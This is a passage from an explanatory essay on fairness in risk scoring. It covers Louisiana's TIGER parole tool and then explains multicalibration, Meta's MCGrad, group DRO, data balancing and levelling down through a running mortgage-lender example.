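Louisiana has gone further than the federal system by using a score, called TIGER, to decide who may apply for parole. ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News investigated the tool in 2025. The state corrections department and Louisiana State University had developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. They intended it to identify the prisoners who most needed counselling, treatment and job training, so that those with high scores would get more help.

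The parole board began considering the scores in 2018, as one factor among many. A law passed in 2024 made a low-risk rating a condition of parole for most people already in prison. A similar condition already applied to at least one route to parole, according to Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017). According to a summary by the Louisiana Legislature, applicants must also have gone three years without a major disciplinary offence and must complete 100 hours of pre-release programming if their prison offers it. The same package of laws abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place after 1 August 2024.

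About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all would otherwise have been eligible for parole. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024 because of the scores. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect, but the other new restrictions probably contributed. WRKF (2026), a Louisiana radio station, reported in January that the low-risk requirement still applied and that parole applications had fallen sharply.

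Most of the facts behind a TIGER score are fixed, including the crime, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Efforts to reform in prison do not affect the score. In the federal data, by contrast, 31% of men with more than one assessment moved to a lower band on PATTERN's general scale before release, and ageing accounted for only about a third of the average fall in their scores.

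ProPublica describes two men with the same rating and similar criminal records. Calvin Alexander, who is 70 and nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, lost his parole hearing in 2024 because his score made him a moderate risk. Alonzo Allen went before the parole board in 2021, when a moderate score did not yet disqualify prisoners. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and the board voted unanimously to release him. He has since held a steady job and kept to the terms of his parole for nearly four years.

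Allen's success does not prove his rating was wrong. If 40 out of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend, 60 do not, and he may be one of the 60. Since 2024, the board can no longer try to identify those 60. One cut-off now decides the outcome for everyone with that score, as with the lender that refuses everyone in S.

State senator Patrick McMath, who sponsored the law, argued that hopeless petitions were crowding out the most deserving prisoners. However, the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Truthdig's *Louisiana Virtually Eliminated Parole. Now It’s Releasing Prisoners to Deport Them* reports that the state also made an exception for prisoners facing deportation, so the board did not have to apply the low-risk requirement at their hearings in August 2025.

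The evidence from Louisiana therefore points mainly to a policy choice, though biased labels may add to the harm. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, told ProPublica that black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest more black people because they patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily. Drug convictions then raise the scores. But black people are nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, so they are not a small group in the tool's data, and nothing in the reporting shows that training gave any group too little weight.

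Elderly and disabled prisoners are a more plausible case of a neglected small group. The factors that ProPublica lists for TIGER do not include current age or health. On PATTERN's general scale, by comparison, a man's points for age fall from 21 in his thirties to zero after 60. If TIGER leaves out age and health, it could badly overstate the risk of someone like Alexander. Testing this would require TIGER's error rates for older prisoners.

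### Tools compared with parole boards

Flawed tools may still be better than the judgement they replace. In Ewert's case, the Canadian government argued that statistical tools are objective and so reduce the bias in clinical assessments. PATTERN's simple general scale places 52% of men in its minimum and low bands, and 27% of those men were rearrested or returned to custody within three years. Releasing the same number of men at random would give a rate of 47%.

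Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, used machine learning to estimate the risk of arrest for people who came before New York's parole board, and compared these predictions with the board's decisions. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the rate of arrests, either overall or for violent felonies, by releasing the people with the lowest predicted risk. They estimated that it could have eliminated racial disparities in release rates at the same time. Since outcomes after parole exist only for people the board released, they also tested the predictions on people who had been refused parole and left prison when their sentences ended.

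This is a strong argument for giving boards a score, but it relies on averages and arrest records. A tool can outperform a board overall and still do worse for a group too small to affect the total. Board members can also consider facts that are too rare to include in a point scale, such as blindness. The former Louisiana board members who spoke to ProPublica did not object to TIGER as one factor among several.

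A low score can also help a prisoner. LSU, which helped develop TIGER, partly credits a low score for a man's release from Angola prison after 44 years. The gains that Laqueur and Copus estimated would come from cases like his, where a score identifies low-risk people the board would otherwise refuse. Louisiana's law does not guarantee those gains, because a moderate or high score makes a prisoner ineligible, but a prisoner with a low score still needs the board's unanimous vote.

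## Multicalibration: accuracy within many groups at once

The official reviews of PATTERN, done after the Justice Department built the tool, compare its scores with outcomes for ten groups defined by race and sex. Multicalibration builds this check into the learning process and extends it to thousands or even millions of overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed it to address their mortgage example, in which a lender gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low score.

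### The definition

Start with a collection of groups, C, in which every group makes up at least a share γ of the population. A predictor is *α-multicalibrated* on C if it is calibrated to within α on every group in C. For every group S in C and every score v, this means that

|v − average true probability of the members of S who score v| ≤ α,

after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group. With α = 0.05, if some members of a group score 0.8, their average true probability must lie between 0.75 and 0.85. The exception is there because a score that only a few members receive is hard to check.

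How much this protects people depends on the groups in C. If C contains only men and women, the lender can still give everyone in a small community the same score. If C contains every possible set of people, a predictor has to match the true probabilities almost exactly, which nobody can learn to do from limited data. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that an auditor can nearly always find a group that an imperfect predictor fails, by collecting the people it got wrong.

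Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit C to *computationally identifiable* groups, whose members a fairly simple test can pick out from the recorded data. The test might be a combination of four attribute values or a small decision tree. In the running example, a test for address, occupation and on-time rent would pick out the 200 good risks in S, although the application form has no question about membership in S. Nobody has to name S in advance or even know that it exists. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, combinations of four values define about 3.7 million groups, and each applicant belongs to about 230,000 of them.

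A weaker standard, *multiaccuracy*, requires only that each group's average score be close to its average true probability. Suppose everyone in a group has a true probability of 0.5, but a predictor scores half of them 1 and the other half 0. The average score is correct, so the predictor meets this standard for the group, even though it gives opposite scores to people with the same true probability. It is not calibrated, because only about half of the people with a score of 1 have the outcome.

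### Finding and correcting the errors

The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give for learning a multicalibrated predictor is a loop:

1. Start with any predictor, even one that gives everybody a score of 0.5.
2. Take a group in C and a band of scores, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and find the members of the group who score in that band. Skip the band if there are very few of them.
3. Compare their average score with the share of them who had the outcome. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all their scores by the gap, keeping each score between 0 and 1.
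4. Repeat until no group and band has too large a gap. Then give everybody in each band the band's average score.

To score new people, a developer can store the shifts as a list and apply them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

Suppose the lender has bought the rent records, has plenty of past cases, and still gives everyone in S a score of 0.54. The test for address, occupation and on-time rent picks out the 200 good risks, whose repayment rate is 0.9, and the algorithm raises their scores by 0.36. The other 300 are now the only members of S in the band from 0.5 to 0.6, so when the algorithm checks S in that band again, it finds a repayment rate of 0.3 and lowers their scores by 0.24. C therefore doesn't need a separate group for people without a good rent record. The lender then approves the 200 and earns 400 units.

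The loop must eventually stop because each shift brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. When a set of people has an average error of δ, shifting their scores by δ lowers the scores' average squared distance from the true probabilities by δ². Over all 10,000 applicants, the first shift in the example lowers this average by 0.02 × 0.36², or 0.0026, and the second lowers it by 0.03 × 0.24², or 0.0017. Together, the shifts remove the 0.0043 that the lender had added to the average by ignoring the rent records.

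The average squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero. Every shift involves a minimum number of people and a minimum error, so it reduces that distance by at least a fixed amount. Allowing for errors in the estimates, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues put this amount at α³λγ/16, where λ is the width of a score band. With α and λ both at 0.1 and γ at 0.02, there can be at most 8 million shifts, though the example needed two.

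The algorithm reuses the same records, and each check depends on earlier shifts, so it may start to fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting how much each check reveals. If the current average prediction for a set of people is close to the observed rate, the check confirms only that it is close. Otherwise, it returns a slightly noisy estimate of the rate. This method comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without exposing individuals. It needs far fewer records than drawing a fresh sample for every check.

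### Accuracy, records and computing time

Many fairness requirements make predictions less accurate, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy by much. Given any class of comparison predictors, there is an α-multicalibrated predictor whose average squared error is less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the class. To get this guarantee, the developer also calibrates within the comparison predictors' score bands. If people whom an existing model scores at about 0.6 repay at different rates, a new predictor that separates them correctly gives them more accurate scores.

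However, with α = 0.01, the 6α allowance lets the error rise by up to 0.06, while ignoring the rent records raises the lender's error by only 0.0043. To guarantee a smaller increase than that, α would have to be below about 0.0007. The worst case is unlikely when the estimates are good, since each shift then reduces the error.

Multicalibration can also make scores more useful. Gopalan and Hu describe a result called *omniprediction*, in which a predictor that is multicalibrated on a rich enough collection performs about as well as the best of a set of benchmark rules for many loss functions at once. A lender whose costs change could keep the same scores and move its cut-off.

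The main cost is in records. Apart from constants and minor terms, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a number of records proportional to

log |C| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

is enough, where |C| is the number of groups. For multiaccuracy, log |C| / (α² × γ) is enough. The table shows how these bounds grow.

| Change | Records for multicalibration | Records for multiaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the smallest protected share, γ | 2.8 times as many | 2 times as many |
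| Halve the tolerance, α | 45 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Square the number of groups | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |

Going from a thousand groups to a million therefore only doubles the requirement, but protecting smaller groups or demanding more precision takes many more records. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the formula without the logarithm gives about 28 million records for multicalibration and 2,000 for multiaccuracy. These are worst-case upper bounds, and real problems may need far fewer. But Hansen and colleagues note that a factor of 1/γ also appears in known lower bounds, so halving the smallest protected share at least doubles the number of records needed in the worst case.

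Computing time grows much faster with the number of groups, because the basic algorithm checks them one at a time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a faster search is possible exactly when another problem, *weak agnostic learning*, can be solved quickly. In that problem, each person has a label between −1 and 1. If membership in some group in C is correlated with the labels, the learner must find a rule that is also correlated with them, though perhaps less strongly. It is "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any group matches the labels well, and "weak" because the rule only has to be slightly better than guessing.

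The search for miscalibrated groups becomes this problem if each person in one score band gets a label equal to half the difference between their score and their outcome. If a group's scores are too high, membership in the group correlates with these labels, and the rule the learner finds shows which scores to change. Conversely, anyone who can compute a multicalibrated predictor can use the signs of its scores to solve the weak agnostic learning problem. The two problems are therefore about equally hard.

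This is a problem in theory because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the computing time for some collections of groups must grow as a power of the number of groups. In practice, Hansen and colleagues say, ordinary training methods usually work well enough as agnostic learners.

### Groups below the minimum share

Multicalibration guarantees nothing for a group whose share is below γ. The 200 good risks in S are 2% of applicants. If the lender sets γ at 5%, S just qualifies but the 200 do not, and giving everyone in S a score of 0.54 satisfies the definition. A predictor can therefore be perfectly multicalibrated on every group with a share of at least γ and still have the original mortgage problem.

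Lowering γ to 2% would include the 200 but raise the bound on the number of records about fourfold. A lender with ten times as many records could lower γ from 5% to about 1.1% at the same tolerance. Large lenders can therefore promise more to small groups than small lenders using the same method can.

Some later definitions also give less weight to small groups above the minimum size. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each group's calibration error by its share of the population. An error of 0.36 for the group of 200 then counts as 0.0072, less than an error of 0.01 for the whole majority. By contrast, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues deliberately measured errors relative to the size of the set, so that many small errors could not go undetected.

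### When ordinary training is enough

Proofs by Liu and colleagues and by Błasiok and colleagues show that a model with a low enough average loss may already be well calibrated within groups, which would leave the correction algorithm little to do. Hansen and colleagues tested how often this happens. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on five tabular datasets, with records such as incomes and mortgage applications, and another 1,700 times on image and language data. In each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

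The table shows some of their results. *Isotonic regression* is a standard recalibration method that maps everyone's scores to new ones using a single rising curve and no information about groups.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest, medical survey | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
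| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Language model, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Neural network, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On the tabular data, models that were already well calibrated overall, such as neural networks and random forests, usually gained little or nothing from the correction. It could even do harm, lowering the neural network's accuracy on the medical survey from 86.4% to 83.5%. Models with badly calibrated scores, such as naive Bayes, gained a lot, but isotonic regression often improved them nearly as much with far fewer resources. On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases.

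Mortgage applications were the main exception among the tabular datasets. There, multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07, even for well-calibrated types of model. But the developer has to hold some records back from ordinary training for the corrections. For the neural network, the worst group did best when Hansen and colleagues held back 40% of the training data, while overall accuracy was highest with 10%. Holding back 40% instead of 10% reduced overall accuracy by about 2%.

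These results are good evidence that developers should check a model before correcting it, but weaker evidence about groups like the 200 good risks. Hansen and colleagues used a short list of simply defined groups, each more than 0.5% of the data, rather than the millions of combinations that the original definition can cover. Isotonic regression, like any recalibration, cannot separate the 200 from the rest of S, so its good results suggest that the groups on the list mostly had the same errors as everyone else.

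Jin and colleagues partly confirm these findings. Their method uses an ensemble of small decision trees, each of which can split on both the existing score and group membership. They tested it on six tasks, including three census tasks with about 50 groups each. The ordinary model already had a low multicalibration error on one task, predicting travel times, but correction clearly helped on the other five. Their starting models for the census tasks were linear, which may explain why they found more to correct than Hansen and colleagues did with neural networks.

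They also tested multiaccuracy, which achieved 89% to 97% of their full method's reduction in the worst group's calibration error on the census tasks. On images and text, it achieved 51% to 70%. For tabular records like a lender's, this less demanding standard may therefore bring most of the benefit, at least when someone has already listed the groups.

### MCGrad at Meta

The largest known use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Meta employees, describes a method that needs a list of features to protect, such as age and country, but not a list of groups. It trains an ensemble of decision trees on these features and the model's existing scores to find and correct errors in the scores. It then repeats this with the corrected scores, because correcting scores in one region can introduce errors in another. It stops when the average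 loss on separate validation records stops falling. If the first round doesn't reduce this loss, the method leaves the original model unchanged.

Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public datasets, always starting from logistic regression. They measured multicalibration by the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. Across a large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 12% for the method of Jin and colleagues, 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. On the short lists of groups that Hansen and colleagues had used, MCGrad reduced it by 54% and the method of Jin and colleagues by 51%, so MCGrad's main advantage is with groups that nobody has specified.

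MCGrad helped least on the two smallest datasets. The reduction was about 3% with 11,079 records and 4% with 30,000, compared with 93% on one of the two largest datasets, which had 3.2 million. MCGrad's default settings may be one reason, because they require at least 160 training records in each final branch of a tree. The 200 good risks are 2% of applicants, so the lender would need about 8,000 training records before they could have a branch of their own. With fewer records, the trees could correct their scores only together with other people's.

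Tax and colleagues say that their experience contradicts Hansen and colleagues, because isotonic regression was not competitive and better multicalibration did not reduce accuracy. Part of the disagreement may come from how each team measured errors. Tax and colleagues used a measure from *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) that divides a group's error by its standard error. In a group of 100,000 people with scores near one half, an average error of 0.016 is ten standard errors. Large datasets can therefore contain errors that are statistically unmistakable but too small to matter much in the tests of Hansen and colleagues.

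Dividing by the standard error also makes the measure less sensitive to errors in small groups. An error of 0.36 for the 200 good risks counts about the same as an error of 0.08 for 3,800 members of the majority with similar scores. This weighting is sensible for deciding whether an error is real, but less so for judging how badly it affects people in the group.

Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests, 24 of 27 models did better with MCGrad than with the existing method, Platt scaling, which adjusts all the scores with a single S-shaped curve. Platt scaling may be easy to beat, since in one census-based test in *Measuring multi-calibration*, it raised the multicalibration error from 0.05 to 0.41, while isotonic regression lowered it slightly. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues tested 120 models. MCGrad lowered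 the average log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, in 88.7% of them and the overall calibration error in 86.0%. A later test of 65 models gave similar results.

In production, the method is fast and usually improves a company's overall measures. However, Tax and colleagues report only overall measures for these models, and those can improve with no change for a small group, so the results don't show that the method makes predictions fairer to protected groups.

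MCGrad's stopping rule also depends on the average, so it discards a round that helps a small group if that round does slightly more harm elsewhere. Tax and colleagues found that engineers would not accept a method that worsened their overall measures, and that many struggled to say which groups needed protection. A method that avoids both problems is more likely to be used, but its users may never check whether it has helped the groups that multicalibration was meant to protect.

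### Too few examples, missing features and unjust data

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may help little when there are too few past loans or no features that identify the applicants likely to repay. Without rent records, for example, 0.54 is already a correct score for every group in S that the lender can identify.

Their guarantee also assumes a random sample of outcomes from the whole population, which a lender with selective labels does not have. A lender that refuses everyone in S would first need trial loans or some other source of outcomes. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) examines whether incomplete or indirect labels could replace some clean ones. In a test on artificial data with a known link between these labels and clean ones, the error in the estimated multicalibration shrank with the square root of the number of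 records, so halving it would take four times as many records, which a small group may not have.

Changing conditions are another risk. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse if the population changes after training.

The ban on disparate treatment would also keep an American lender from basing corrections directly on race or sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider it an advantage that their approach can define groups by any features, without singling out sensitive ones. But a lender limited to permitted features could protect a racial minority only to the extent that those features identified its members.

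They call unfair data the most important problem that multicalibration does not address. If past discrimination has lowered incomes in S, its members may really be less likely to repay, and an accurate score passes the disadvantage on. Multicalibration also makes the scores follow biased labels more closely rather than correcting them.

### The dispute over equal error rates

Another view is that a fair predictor should make mistakes equally often in each group. *Equalised odds*, for example, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group, and that people who would default also have the same chance as their counterparts in other groups. Except in special cases, a predictor cannot both be calibrated in every group and have balanced errors across groups.

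The lender's corrected scores show the conflict. In S, 270 people would repay, and the lender approves 180, or two-thirds. Suppose 7,000 members of the majority would repay and the lender approves 5,600, or 80%. To reach 80% in S, it would have to approve 36 more of those who would repay. These people lack a good rent record, and the lender can't tell them apart from the others who lack one, so it would have to make about 120 extra loans, of which 84 would end in default. The extra loans would cost it 480 units, more than the 400 it earns from the 200 good risks.

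Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that such a difference is not necessarily a sign of discrimination, as their example of the two rainy cities was meant to show. They also give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is rare in the general population but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering Ashkenazi patients' predicted risks to equalise error rates would give them worse information about their health. Multicalibration would instead require a testing company to look for differences in risk within the Ashkenazi population as well as outside it, rather than rely on ancestry alone.

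At about the same time, a separate team proposed extending equal error rates to many subgroups, but this can add to the conflict. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues borrow an example in which the strongest students in one population apply to study engineering, while the strongest in the general population apply to study business. Accurate predictions of success might be balanced between the two populations overall, but forcing them to balance within each subject would be unfair to qualified applicants from both populations.

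Supporters of equal error rates can reply that they intend to depart from the true probabilities. If members of S earn less because of past discrimination, a lender or a government may decide that they should get more loans than an accurate score would justify. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that such "corrective discrimination" is important in many settings, but say that multicalibration serves a different purpose.

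Multicalibration is a better standard for detecting neglect than equal error rates, because unequal error rates are only weak evidence of neglect. But it does not determine how much a lender should give up to compensate for an unjust past. In the example, such a policy costs 480 units, and the 84 people who default would also bear part of the cost.

The two approaches can also work in sequence. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggested applying corrective measures to scores that are already multicalibrated. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) tested a method of this kind on census data from Pennsylvania, with overlapping groups defined by sex and race. The method adjusts the decisions made from an existing model's scores without retraining the model. The decisions quickly came close to meeting the chosen fairness constraints, even though the model was not guaranteed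 to be multicalibrated.

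## Reweighting and training for the worst-off group

Multicalibration finds and corrects errors in a model's scores. A developer can also change the training objective so that errors in a small group count for more.

### Two new objectives

*Loss weighting* adds a further weight to each group's term in the average loss:

weighted loss = w_S × 0.05 × L_S(f) + w_M × 0.95 × L_M(f).

If each weight is one divided by the group's share, both groups have the same total weight. An error about a member of S then counts 19 times as much as an error about a member of the majority.

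*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, ignores the shares and minimises the loss of whichever group the predictor serves worst:

worst-group loss = the larger of L_S(f) and L_M(f).

Training for the worst-off group also prepares the model for any future mix of the groups, since no mix can have a higher average loss than the worst group alone.

The lender's shared rule for rent records, with one effect b for everybody, shows how the objectives differ. The true effect is 0.6 in S and zero in the majority, and 40% of each group have a good record. If the noise is 0.162 in S and, say, 0.133 in the majority, the losses are

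L_S = 0.162 + 0.24 × (0.6 − b)²

L_M = 0.133 + 0.24 × b².

| Objective | Effect of rent record | Loss in S | Loss in majority | Average loss | Score in S with good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.03 | 0.240 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.56 |
| Equal group weights | 0.30 | 0.184 | 0.155 | 0.156 | 0.72 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.40 | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.78 |
| Average loss, separate effects | 0.60 in S, 0 in majority | 0.162 | 0.133 | 0.134 | 0.90 |

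Either new objective lifts the 200 good risks in S above the cut-off of 0.7. Group DRO raises b more than equal weights do, because S is harder to predict and group DRO keeps raising b until the two groups' losses match. This makes scores for the majority less accurate. With b at 0.40, a majority applicant with a true probability of 0.8 and no good rent record scores 0.64, so the lender refuses them even though rent records have no bearing on their risk.

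The two new objectives only move error from one group to the other. Using a second coefficient, as in the last row, is better for both groups than either objective.

### One step of worst-group training

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a widely used training method for group DRO. It keeps a running weight q for each group and alternates between updating these weights and updating the model. Suppose the lender starts from the ordinary rule, with b at 0.03 and both weights at 0.5:

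1. Measure the losses, which are 0.240 in S and 0.133 in the majority.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e raised to the power of its loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The weight on S rises to 0.527 and the weight on the majority falls to 0.473.
3. Change b in the direction that lowers the weighted sum of the losses. The slope at 0.03 is −0.137, so with a step size of 0.5, b rises to about 0.10.

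The loss in S is still higher, so the next step shifts more weight to S. With enough small steps, b approaches 0.40 and the weight on S approaches two-thirds. In practice, the method estimates the losses from one case or a small batch at a time.

The lender could have reached the same rule by giving each member of S a fixed weight 38 times that of each member of the majority. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist whenever the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, as it is here. But finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and weights that work may not exist for them.

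### Why worst-group training needed strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a few. In the Waterbirds dataset, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is usually a good clue. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples the second sentence contains such a word and still follows from the first.

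At first, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with either objective. Large neural networks can memorise their training data, and the ordinary models classified at least 99.9% of training examples correctly even in the worst group. When the training loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

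The researchers then prevented memorisation with a regularisation penalty at least a thousand times the usual one. With the average objective, this lowered accuracy for the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. With group DRO and the same penalty, worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. This is some of the clearest experimental support for the argument about neglect, because once a model could no longer fit every example, the objective determined which errors remained, and the average objective left them in the rare group. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping training early did.

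Even a regularised model is less accurate on new cases from a small group than on the group's training cases. In the smallest Waterbirds group, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on the training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of the group's training examples and C is a constant the developer tunes. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

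The table compares the three objectives after the researchers had tuned the settings for each.

| Task | Worst group: average loss | Worst group: equal weights | Worst group: group DRO | Everyone: average loss | Everyone: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

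### Simple balancing and ordinary trees

Later comparisons suggested that simpler methods could compete with group DRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used the same three tasks and a fourth, detecting toxic online comments. One of the alternatives they tested, *subsampling*, discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of the 4,795 images.

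Each method was tested with 50 combinations of settings on each task. Averaged over the four tasks, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% with equal group weights, 78.8% with subsampling and 80.5% with group DRO. Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three tasks, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and subsampling was about seven times faster.

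Ordinary training also did much better than in the earlier study, reaching 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, probably because Idrissi and colleagues tuned it over a wider range of settings. *Contextures* (2025) describes a large study that found reweighting no better than ordinary training on most real datasets and attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned baselines. Equal weights made almost no difference to Blattner and Nelson's credit models.

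*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model on tabular data, which is very different from images and sentences. Its eight datasets included German credit records and the data on defendants in Broward County. Two sensitive attributes, such as race and sex, divided each dataset into four groups. Across more than 340,000 configurations, ordinary tree ensembles matched or beat group DRO and the other specialised methods on worst-group accuracy. Two specialised methods did slightly better on one dataset each, but neither difference was statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, the tree method XGBoost was significantly better than the DRO methods, both overall and in the worst group. XGBoost also needed far less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on an ordinary processor, while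 3,250 runs of one DRO method took 58 days on a graphics processor.

Gardner and colleagues could not explain why trees did so well. They trained the DRO models as neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. But the result fits the lender example, where the more flexible rule did best.

### A 2026 benchmark

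In a more recent comparison, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) got different results with models that are pre-trained on many tables and predict a new case by comparing it with labelled examples. Their method uses group DRO to retrain only the part of the model that determines which examples it attends to, which is 0.016% of the model. It estimates the groups by clustering similar cases, so it needs no group labels. They tested it on five tasks, including predicting credit defaults.

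| Method | Needs group labels | Worst-group accuracy, five tasks | Worst-group accuracy, credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 46.0% | 30.7% |
| Group DRO, neural network | Yes | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Pre-trained model, examples balanced by group | Yes | 72.0% | 57.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | No | 72.6% | 60.4% |

Trees now come last by a wide margin, mainly because the groups are defined differently. Gardner and colleagues compared people by race and sex, while Kim and colleagues combined each attribute with the outcome, so one group might be women who defaulted. A model that predicts default only when the probability is above 50% will miss most defaulters of either sex. Much of the 30.7% may therefore reflect how rare default is rather than poor predictions for a small community, and a lender could address that by lowering the cut-off for predicting default. Rarity may not be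 the whole explanation, since giving both outcomes equal weight while fine-tuning the pre-trained model raised its worst-group accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The benchmark confirms that simple balancing does about as well as group DRO, but it provides less evidence about whether a group like S would gain from either method.

### Levelling down

One objection to fairness methods is that they can create equality by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down* and focus on cases where the harm to one group does not help the other. For example, if a screening test finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, a developer can equalise the rates by missing more cancers in the first group. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this harms patients only to equalise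 a statistic, shows a lack of equal concern and does not serve the purpose of equality law.

The objection applies directly to a rule that requires equal losses. When the lender's model includes a separate effect of the rent record for each group, the remaining losses, 0.162 in S and 0.133 in the majority, come only from noise. The lender could then equalise them only by making predictions for the majority worse.

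Group DRO neither requires levelling down nor rules it out. The worst-group loss is 0.162 whether the majority's loss is 0.133 or 0.160, so the developer needs a second criterion, such as choosing the model with the lowest average loss among those that do equally well for the worst group. With a shared effect, group DRO does harm the majority, but S gains from it, so this is not levelling down. Whether the exchange is fair depends partly on whether the lender could have avoided it by using a more flexible rule.

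A defender of equality could reply that when two groups compete for benefits such as college places, lowering one group's advantage can help the other. This defence does not work for cancer screening, where a missed tumour in one group helps nobody.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with *minimum rate constraints*. A requirement to find at least 80% of cancers in every group obliges the developer to improve the test for any group below that rate and gives no reason to make it worse for the others. Developers should also report results for each group before and after any change, because averages can hide which groups became worse off. Over 12 tasks in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), models trained for equality were between 5.0% and 10.7% less accurate on average than a standard pre-trained model. This drop could come from useful trade-offs or from pure levelling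 down.

### Groups with noisy outcomes

Group DRO compares groups' total losses, including the part due to noise. If one group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict, its loss may stay the highest whatever the model does, and training will keep concentrating on that group.

This can even harm the small group. Suppose the noise in the majority is 0.22 instead of 0.133. With a shared effect, group DRO then sets b at about 0.10, so members of S with a good rent record score 0.60 and the lender refuses them. If the majority's outcomes were coin tosses, with noise of 0.25, the majority would be the worst-off group at every value of b. Group DRO would then set b to zero, and S would do worse than under the average objective.

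The natural fix is to compare groups by excess loss, which is a group's loss minus its noise. The lender would then choose 0.30 however noisy the majority is. But the noise has to be estimated, which Chen and colleagues found very hard with many features. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) concludes more generally that no single way of setting up a DRO problem guarantees socially acceptable results.

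Chance can also make a group look worse off than it is. Suppose a model is right about 80% of people in each of 20 groups, and the developer checks 25 people per group. The lowest measured accuracy among the 20 will typically be about 64%, and a developer who then concentrates on that group is responding to sampling error.

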